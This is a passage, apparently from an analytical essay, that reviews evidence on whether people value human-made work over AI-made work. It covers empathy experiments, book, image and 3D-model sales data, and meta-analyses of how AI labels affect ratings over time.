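Emotional support is harder to separate from its source, because a grieving person partly wants someone to feel something about her loss. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave each a reply written by a person or an AI. They labeled the replies as human or AI independently of who had written them. AI replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained people did, according to USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. When the labels were true, the two effects cancelled and human and AI replies did about equally well, as Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Their own 556 participants still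 preferred AI replies when they knew the source, even over replies from trained crisis responders. But these participants were judging replies to other people's troubles, so they had less reason to mind who wrote them.

Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues (2025) had AI write every reply and told half the recipients that a person had written theirs. In their first study, with 725 people, the human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.34 SD. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study as a class project at Stanford with a newer model. Each participant described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for the reply. Among the 272 people Zhao analysed, those who believed a person had written the reply rated its empathy about 0.7 points higher on a ten-point scale, or 0.47 SD.

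In Rubin's work, as Harvard's D3 Institute reports, replies that expressed shared feeling or care were rated higher when labelled as human, while replies that only showed understanding of the person's situation got nearly the same ratings under both labels. Zhao found the same pattern. This is the clearest difference between factual and emotional help in these experiments. People may accept an AI's explanation of their situation, but they give less weight to its claim to share their sadness once they know it comes from an AI. A better record of accuracy could remove a penalty for medical advice, but better AI writing would not obviously remove the penalty for expressing emotion.

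### Waiting as a price

Rubin and colleagues asked people how long they would wait rather than how much money they would pay, much as Abel and Johnson let readers type in exchange for a story. In one experiment, according to the magazine Nautilus, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply to an emotional experience instead of getting a chatbot's immediately. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, the announcement from Perry's university, the Hebrew University, describes waits of days or weeks.

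The two versions imply very different premiums. Suppose an immediate AI reply is worth A to someone, an immediate human reply is worth H, and any reply keeps a share r of its value for each week of delay. She should wait t weeks for the person if

H × rᵗ > A

If comfort loses a tenth of its value each week (r = 0.9), someone willing to wait four weeks for a human reply values it at least 1.5 times as much as an AI one. Someone willing to wait two years would value it over 50,000 times as much. That is implausibly high for a stranger's message, so the people who accepted a two-year wait probably did not expect comfort to fade, or did not need any when they answered. They may also have been expressing a principle, which is easy to do when the wait is hypothetical.

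Waiting is hard for someone in distress, and an experiment could measure how hard by recruiting people at such times and delaying the reply for as long as they had agreed to wait. The remaining 60% apparently would not wait, which matters to anyone planning to sell slower human support.

### Choosing who listens

Two sets of experiments in 2026 let people choose between a human and an AI and then gave them real replies. The results were opposite. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found that people preferred humans in all four studies. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that most people chose the AI.

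| | Wenger and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people chose | The author of one written reply | The partner for a text conversation |
| The human on offer | A stranger, in one study sometimes a trained crisis responder | Another participant |
| Share of choices for the human | 57–62% | 25–37% |
| Who got the better ratings | AI, in every study | AI, but only from people who had chosen it |

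In the last of Wenger's studies, 148 people each described six of their own experiences, chose whether a person or an AI would respond to each, and later received replies to up to two of them. They chose a person 58% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.26 points out of 7. Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox. But people rated only replies from the source they had chosen for that situation, so the comparison favors the AI if they chose it for problems that a chatbot handles well. The AI's lead also fell from over 0.8 points to about 0.2 when the researchers selected good human replies.

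People also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, although they knew which ones it had written. This fits poorly with the idea that people credit work with more effort when it is labeled as human. People seem to see effort in a long, attentive message even when a machine wrote it in seconds.

The choices in both sets cost nothing, so they show which source people prefer at equal prices, not how much they would pay for it.

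Shi and colleagues suggest that live conversation explains the difference, because people expect a human listener to judge them. Across their first three studies, people expected a human partner to be more supportive than an AI, by 0.43 SD, but also more judgemental, by 0.71 SD. Someone ashamed of what she has done may well pay to avoid involving another person, which would make the human premium negative for her. The difference also depended on the human partner being a stranger. When the question in a fourth study did not specify a stranger, more people preferred to discuss personal matters with a human.

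The choice also depends on which one people have just tried. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a human or an AI for five minutes, regardless of which they had asked for. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days, preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Researchers may therefore measure a larger premium for human support among people new to chatbots than they would find a month later.

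None of the human listeners in these experiments could offer the lasting commitment that a friend or a regular therapist can. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people value human empathy because it helps them judge how close someone is to them and whether that person will stand by them later. A stranger who writes one anonymous message promises neither closeness nor future support, so the message offers little human commitment to pay for. A therapist who sees the same client every week does sell some commitment, and an experiment with single replies would not measure what the client pays for it.

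## Sales, reviews and use in real markets

Shops and platforms record what people choose outside experiments. If buyers will pay extra for human work, that should appear in sales data. But people who sell AI work also differ from other sellers in skill, prices, promotion and honesty about their methods, all of which affect sales.

If AI pictures are cheaper than human ones, the lower price raises their sales and hides part of any extra that buyers would pay for human work. Sellers who expect an AI label to cost them money also have a reason to leave it off. If the sellers with the best AI pictures leave it off, only the worse AI pictures carry the label, which makes it look more damaging than it is.

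### Books that carry no label

Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but does not show the declaration to shoppers, so comparing sales of human and AI books there is close to a blind comparison. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the full text of 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, through the AI detector Pangram. The books came out between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed any use of AI. The table gives their sales up to 90 days after release.

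| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% of the book | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book in the bottom row sold 53% as many copies as the average book in the top row, at about 8% less per copy. Amazon had not labelled these books. If it had, an analyst might well have blamed the label for the shortfall.

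Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that much of the shortfall comes from differences in which authors use AI. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 Amazon e-books through the same detector and used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month. Among 2023 releases in eight narrower categories, AI books received 89% fewer ratings overall, but only 35% fewer than other books by the same author. Authors who had sold poorly before ChatGPT were more likely to use AI. By 2025 these gaps had narrowed to about 78% and 30%.

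Meanwhile, the novels in the bottom row of the table rose from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of copies sold in the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful of them earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales. These sales don't show that readers are indifferent to authorship, because a reader who would pay extra for a human author can't do so when the shop doesn't tell her which books have one.

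Human authors may be losing money as a result. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared novels released in 2023 and 2025 and found that revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres, even for books with no AI text. It rose 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, which AI reached last. Genres differ in many other ways, so this is only an association. The researchers also had no data to test whether labels would have protected human authors.

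### Readers who suspect an AI

Some readers suspect, without being told, that an AI wrote a book. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected reviews of 78 books from eight Amazon bestseller lists and had a language model score how strongly each reviewer who gave three stars or fewer suspected AI authorship. Of these 863 reviews, 38 (4.4%) voiced a suspicion. The share was 5.7% for gardening books and 35.1% for books about generative AI, though the latter figure rests on 13 suspicious reviews of three titles.

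Reviewers' suspicions of AI are partly detection and partly complaints about quality. One reviewer of a herbal guide wrote that its author did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. But two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT, and seven of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify gave no evidence. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did, by 0.90 SD. Some probably disliked the book first and blamed AI afterwards, much as people in the picture and poetry tests attributed the works they liked to humans.

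Suspicion of AI authorship had no visible effect on sales. Books with at least one review voicing suspicion had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller list, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the method was unlikely to detect a large effect, because it sampled only books near the top of the lists and would have missed any that accusations had driven off. Popular books also attract more reviews, which makes an accusation more likely. The most accused book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had a rating of 4.1 stars although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship. People who buy a book about ChatGPT may mind AI help less than most readers would.

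### Pictures with a visible label

Two studies cover platforms that show viewers which pictures an AI made, and both have a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image websites, where businesses, bloggers and journalists pay a subscription to use pictures. In December 2022 the website announced that it would accept AI images. It required sellers to label them, and it suspends sellers who lie about this. Every image costs the same, so price differences can't affect the comparison.

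The website kept AI images out of searches for brands such as Starbucks, for legal reasons, so Goldberg and Lam used 395 brand searches as the comparison group for about 1,450 others. From the seventh month after the announcement, monthly sales in the other searches were about 40% higher than expected from the brand searches. Sales of images made without AI were about a third lower.

The labelled AI images seem to have sold about as readily as the rest. The share of new images that found a buyer fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 5.6 points for images made without AI, so the AI images cannot have lowered the overall share by much. These buyers therefore had no strong aversion to the label, unless the AI images were much better or fitted the searches more closely.

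A smaller human premium could still exist if buyers would have preferred the AI images without labels and that preference offset it. The data can't separate the two effects, because the website labelled AI images from the day it first accepted them. The comparison group is also unusual, since 82% of new brand images found a buyer before the change, compared with 24% of the others. Someone who needs a picture of a petrol station for a news story also has little reason to care who made it.

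People who follow artists might care more. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a website where people share drawings in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Each post shows publicly whether an AI made it, based on the creator's statement and the website's checks. On 3 October 2022, the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was good at this style but could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. By November, AI accounted for 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, so comics could serve as the comparison group.

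Relative to comics, illustrations by artists who were already on Pixiv received 28.5–32.4% fewer new bookmarks each month after the release. Illustrators also uploaded 10.1% fewer posts, and those who linked to paid websites uploaded 14.3% fewer. Bookmarks fell most for franchises, such as Pokémon, where newcomers had posted the most AI pictures relative to the franchise's size. Human artists lost attention even though viewers could see which pictures were AI-made. Bookmarks are free, but artists on Pixiv earn money by turning viewers into paying subscribers.

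The bookmark counts also show how easily market data mislead.

| Average new bookmarks per post per month | Illustrations without AI | AI illustrations |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 29.3 | 50.7 |
| Posts up to three months old | 75.2 | 63.2 |

Among recent posts, AI pictures received 16% fewer bookmarks than pictures made without AI. They look more popular in the first row because posts collect most of their bookmarks early and nearly all the AI posts were new. The 16% gap does not measure a human premium, because most of the pictures without AI date from before the generator's release, when illustrations in general received more bookmarks. Bookmarks fell by about 30% afterwards, which could account for the whole gap. The few established artists who switched to AI also tended to be newer to Pixiv and probably had fewer followers.

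In May 2023, after the period the study covers, Pixiv changed how viewers could filter out AI works. Comparing data from before and after the change might show how many people avoid AI pictures when it is easy to do so. But Pixiv restricted mass uploads at the same time, so the filter's effect would be hard to isolate.

### Many uploads, few buyers

AI-generated products also sell poorly on CGTrader, a website where architects, game designers and film-makers buy 3D models. Rogelberg (2026), in *Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets*, reports that one in six models uploaded between June 2025 and May 2026 was AI-generated, but AI models made up only 2.6% of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue.

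Comparing one in six with 2.6% overstates buyers' reluctance. The website has more than two million models, most of them presumably uploaded before it began accepting AI work about a year earlier, and those older models compete for the same sales. The fair comparison is with AI's share of the whole catalogue, which must be much smaller than one in six. Revenue is better evidence, because the figures imply that the average AI model sold for about 58% less than the average human one. Customers gave quality as a reason. Of those surveyed, 20% had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, while 5% had tried one that worked well. CGTrader's chief executive also attributed the preference for human models to quality.

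Smartphone apps show a similar pattern. Dennis Zhang, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, measured app releases after the coding agents Claude Code and Codex became widely available. Rogelberg reports that by April 2026 the agents had raised the number of new apps by about 160% compared with two years earlier, but the number of apps with more than ten reviews fell significantly. Zhang does not present this as proof that the agents caused the fall. He suggests that apps made by inexperienced people using the agents may be worse, and that customers may value a human contribution for its own sake.

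The first explanation does not require a human premium, and it seems more likely for most apps because app store shoppers rarely know who or what wrote the code. New apps also need time to collect reviews, and each is harder to find when many are released. Many would therefore go unused even if they were as good as older apps.

### Christie's and a few collectors

In early 2025 the auction house Christie's held its first sale of AI art, despite an open letter from about 6,500 people asking Christie's to cancel it. According to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025), the sale raised $728,784, including $277,200 for one work by the artist Refik Anadol. Of the 34 lots, eight sold for less than the low estimate and six had no reported bid.

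These prices show that a few collectors will pay a lot for AI art, but there was no matching sale of human art for comparison. Christie's listed each lot under the artist's name and year of birth, and presented AI mostly as a tool. Buyers may have been paying for Anadol's reputation, much as they would for a painter's. Similarly, the portrait of Alan Turing that sold at Sotheby's for about $1 million in 2024 came from Ai-Da, a robot with a face, a name and a public following.

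### Designing a field test

None of these studies compares the same works on sale with and without a label. A large shop could do this. Amazon, for example, already collects authors' declarations about AI and could show them to a random half of shoppers. Both halves would see the same books at the same prices, and nobody would read anything false. The shop would need to label human-written books too, because shoppers who see AI labels on some books will draw conclusions about the others.

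Authors' declarations alone would not be reliable enough, since those who would lose the most from a label have the strongest reason not to disclose their use of AI. The shop could check the text with a detector, but it can't identify a plot that an AI outlined and a person wrote up. A safer test would use books with documented origins, such as manuscripts from before 2022 and novels that the researchers generated themselves.

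The half of shoppers who see the label and the half who don't would normally share one bestseller list and one set of reviews. If the label put people off, an AI book would slip down the list even for shoppers who never saw the label, and the measured effect would shrink. The shop could avoid this by ranking books separately for each half.

The test would also have to be large. If 2% of visits to a book's page end in a purchase, a human premium might change that rate by 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of sales. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 154,000 visits in each of four groups (human and AI books, each with and without labels), or 615,000 in all. A big online shop could run a test of that size, but it is far beyond a university laboratory.

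To measure how much a label is worth to buyers, a shop would have to randomise prices as well as labels, because sales at a fixed price show only how many buyers the label gains or loses. If an AI novel sells as many copies at £2.49 with an AI label as at £2.99 without one, the label lowers the price the seller can charge by 50p. The human premium is that 50p plus whatever a human label adds to the price of a human-written novel.

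## Pooled results and change over time

No university experiment on AI labels comes near the 615,000 page visits that a shop's field test would need, but researchers can combine many small experiments in a meta-analysis. They convert each result to a common scale, usually standard deviations, and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies:

weight of a study = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

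SE is the study's standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. τ is above zero if, say, a label matters more for poems than for dance music. When τ is zero, halving a study's standard error gives it four times the weight. When τ is large, all studies count about equally, because even a huge study measures the effect in only one setting.

### What averaging can't repair

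Averaging studies reduces random error but not any bias they share. If thirty experiments ask people what they would hypothetically pay, and people overstate it by 21%, the average will also be 21% too high, despite its narrow confidence interval.

Unpublished studies are harder to spot. Suppose an AI label lowers ratings by 0.10 SD, and many teams each test it on 200 people. About one team in ten will find a significant penalty. If only those teams publish, the average published penalty will be about 0.34 SD, more than three times the true effect.

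*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of how well people and AI work together, describes the usual checks for this publication bias. Researchers plot each effect against its standard error. Without bias, the points should spread evenly around the average, so a gap where small, non-significant studies would appear suggests that some went unpublished. Egger's regression test looks for the same bias by checking whether less precise studies report larger effects. Neither check is very informative when the studies are all about the same size.

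A team that reports all its experiments avoids the problem for its own work. Raj and colleagues pooled all 16 of their writing experiments, leaving out one pilot because some of its texts were non-fiction. Their *Online Appendix* reports similar results with the pilot included. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine article, gives the pooled effect as −0.327, probably in points on the seven-point scale. Of that, −0.292, or 89%, was mediated by how authentic readers found the text.

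### Art labels from 2017 to 2024

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined experiments on pictures published between January 2017 and September 2024. De Rooij extracted 191 effects, according to *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026). The table covers the 159 that he sorted into three kinds of response.

| What people judged | Studies | Effects | Pooled penalty for AI |
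|---|---|---|---|
| Visual qualities such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small |
| Meaning, including profundity and skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate |
| Emotion and value, including liking and beauty | 27 | 94 | Small |

By convention, an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of about 0.5 is moderate. In one experiment, Bellaiche and colleagues also found that the label mattered most for qualities people can't see. The penalty for colour is more surprising, but it is based on six studies, and in Horton's experiments it disappeared when people knew that every picture came from an AI.

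The paper's abstract describes the sizes of the penalties only in words and doesn't mention a test for publication bias. If small studies that found no penalty are missing, the true penalties are smaller than the pooled estimates.

The penalties also varied more between studies than chance can explain, even after de Rooij allowed for several differences between them. Older participants penalised AI more. The penalty was smaller for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract ones in judgements of meaning, but larger in emotional response. Online experiments found a stronger bias than those in laboratories and galleries, so the average may overstate the bias when people see a picture in person.

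De Rooij's main worry is that many of the experiments described the AI as an artist working on its own, whereas artists usually use AI as a material or tool. Some of the penalty may therefore be a reaction to the idea of machines replacing artists. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a broader meta-analysis, supports him. It compared how people respond to AI and to humans in many fields, from management to medicine. People marked down AI with extensive autonomy by 0.28 SD, but AI with limited autonomy by only 0.05 SD. However, Raj's readers penalised a person writing with AI as much as AI alone. De Rooij is now testing the bias in galleries and museums, and expected first results in late 2026.

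### News, advertising and trust

The label's effect on news is also small. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found that people rated both the stated source and the article slightly less credible when the article was labeled as AI-written. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, found a small loss of credibility across 30 experiments. Kim, Lee and Park also found that the penalty was larger when a person had actually written the article. Readers may find an AI label more jarring on human prose, or a human label may do little for prose that already reads like a machine's.

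MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes eight advertising studies by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice, some using data from Meta. Disclosing AI use lowered the click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points, and by more for handmade products. The article calls this a meta-analysis, but a single team's studies are likely to share methods. It also gives no baseline rate, so readers can't work out the proportion of clicks lost.

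A seller who admits to using AI may also lose trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not the disclosure was voluntary. Trust in a seller and the price of a picture can change separately, as they did for readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung.

### No pooled estimate for incentivised prices

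Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of incentivised prices for human and AI work. The closest available evidence is a subset of Zehnle and colleagues' data, which covers 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. Their analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, reports an average gap of −0.21 SD, meaning people responded less favourably to AI.

In 52 of the 440 effects, participants had a real incentive to answer or act truthfully. The gap for these effects was −0.16 SD (95% confidence interval about −0.36 to +0.04), compared with −0.22 SD for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The output does not separate prices from other incentivised responses, such as following a forecast. Zehnle and colleagues say that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. The gap was smaller where researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23) but slightly larger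 in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21), and both differences could be due to chance.

For creative work, two incentivised experiments provide enough information to estimate a rough pooled premium. Abel and Johnson used a story, and Conlon and Schwardmann used games, which sold for about 36 cents when people had designed them. Dividing each premium by the price of the human work puts the two on the same scale.

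| | Premium | As a share of the price | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story ending | 0.2 cents | 1.1% | 7.2% | 57% |
| Games | 0.8 cents | 2.2% | 8.3% | 43% |
| Both | | 1.6% | 5.4% | |

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled premium runs from about −9% to +12%. The data are therefore consistent with no premium, and also with a discount on AI work as large as the 6.2% rating penalty for writing. If students valued the prints at around £4, adding the Newcastle auctions of matched pictures would narrow the interval by only about a tenth.

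The calculation assumes that τ is zero, and two studies are too few to check that. Both experiments also sold something for pennies, online and in private, and neither offered a print by a living artist. Averaging the results can't remove the effects of these shared features. Publication bias may be less of a problem here than for ratings, because a finding that people pay the same for AI work is surprising enough to publish.

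### Is the penalty shrinking?

There is no evidence yet on whether the premium people actually pay is growing or shrinking. The evidence on ratings and attitudes is mixed.

Zehnle and colleagues grouped effects from studies dated 2002 to 2023 by period. The table gives the gap, in standard deviations, between responses to AI and responses to humans.

| Period | All responses | Thoughts | Feelings | Behaviour |
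|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The fall from −0.42 to −0.12 is too large to be due to chance. In the latest period people thought as well of AI as of humans, but their feelings and behaviour still favoured humans. We would expect this if people had raised their expectations of AI while keeping some preference for humans unrelated to quality. But the drop in the effect on behaviour, from −0.32 to −0.19, could easily be due to chance. Only 18% of the effects come from entertainment and lifestyle, so the trend mostly reflects algorithms in fields such as management and finance. The data also stop in 2023, when few people had much experience of generative AI.

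Newer studies don't clearly show whether the trend has continued. Raj and colleagues found a penalty for AI-labelled writing in 2023 and 2024, and Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for short fiction in 2026, but the stories, readers and technology were different. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that a label's wording, placement and look affect how people interpret it. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which an AI label reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Any of these differences could make two studies disagree, even if they were run at the same time.

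Comparing two studies reveals little about change over time, because effects vary so much between studies. In the data from Zehnle and colleagues, the standard deviation of true effects (τ) is 0.5 SD, so about a third of true effects would favour AI, even though the average favours humans. Researchers would then need about 390 studies in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 SD. Results vary less among label experiments on creative work, but with a τ of 0.2 SD, researchers would still need about 63 studies in each period. De Rooij's largest group has only 27 studies, from nearly eight years.

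Running the same protocol twice gives better evidence of change over time, but few teams have done it. Raj and colleagues used nearly the same procedure from March 2023 onwards, but could not say why first-person writing seemed to matter in one experiment and hardly at all in another. They suggest that the kind of text, the better AI model or the fading novelty of ChatGPT could explain the difference. Zhao's replication of Rubin's empathy experiment used a newer model and found an advantage for the human label that was 0.13 SD larger. The standard error of that difference is about 0.14 SD, so it does not show a change in either direction. The second Newcastle auction study nearly repeated the first, again with real money, but changed the bidders, the pictures and the setting.

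### A moving baseline

Experiments that compare an AI label with no label have a further problem, because what people assume about unlabelled work may be changing. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) tracked a Reddit forum where users guess whether media are real or AI-made. The odds that the forum would mistake a real post for AI rose by about 16% a month. These users are unusually suspicious, but if the wider public is also becoming more suspicious, even slowly, the no-label baseline is changing.

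As fewer readers assume that a person wrote an unlabelled story, adding an AI label appears to lower its value less, even if readers' preferences stay the same. De Rooij's meta-analysis combines experiments that compare an AI label with no label and experiments that compare it with a human label, so part of any decline in the effect over the years in data like his could come from this change in assumptions. Experiments that compare AI and human labels avoid the problem, provided people believe the labels.

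### Experience with AI

If people mark AI work down because they don't know it well, those who use AI most should penalise it least, but the results are mixed. In the pilot by Raj and colleagues, 1,383 Americans read short pieces on subjects such as the moon landing, and familiarity with tools like ChatGPT did not change the effect of the label. In their poem experiment, people who knew these tools well seemed to penalise first-person poems less, but the result was marginal (p = 0.076 for creativity and 0.089 for quality) and was one of several exploratory comparisons.

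*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found a clearer difference in 990 evaluations of writing. Disclosing AI authorship lowered trust and liking, most for social and personal messages and less among people with higher AI literacy. By contrast, a researcher writing in Scientific American reports that in three experiments of 100 people each, those who knew more about AI art judged it more harshly on moral grounds. The researcher concludes that people learn this resistance over time.

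These results may not conflict, because knowing a lot about AI can mean using a chatbot every day or having read about artists suing AI companies. Enthusiasts also choose to use AI more, so a smaller penalty among experienced users does not show that experience reduced it. To test that, researchers have to assign the experience at random. Shi and colleagues did so for emotional support and found that five minutes with an AI made people more likely to choose one next time. No comparable experiment seems to exist for what people pay for pictures, songs or stories.

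De Rooij takes the stronger bias among older people as a sign of a generational shift. If so, the penalty would fade as today's young people age. But people might instead grow less tolerant as they get older, and Zehnle and colleagues found no relation between a sample's average age and its response to AI.

Repeated surveys at least use the same question each time. Luminate's surveys found that interest in AI-made music fell during 2025, even as the systems improved. But they measure interest in a category, and people who dislike the category can still enjoy a particular song.

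Researchers could measure the trend in ratings cheaply by rerunning one label-swap experiment every year with the same works, wording and questions. If the penalty were 0.2 SD in the first year, they would need about 6,300 people in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting that it had halved.
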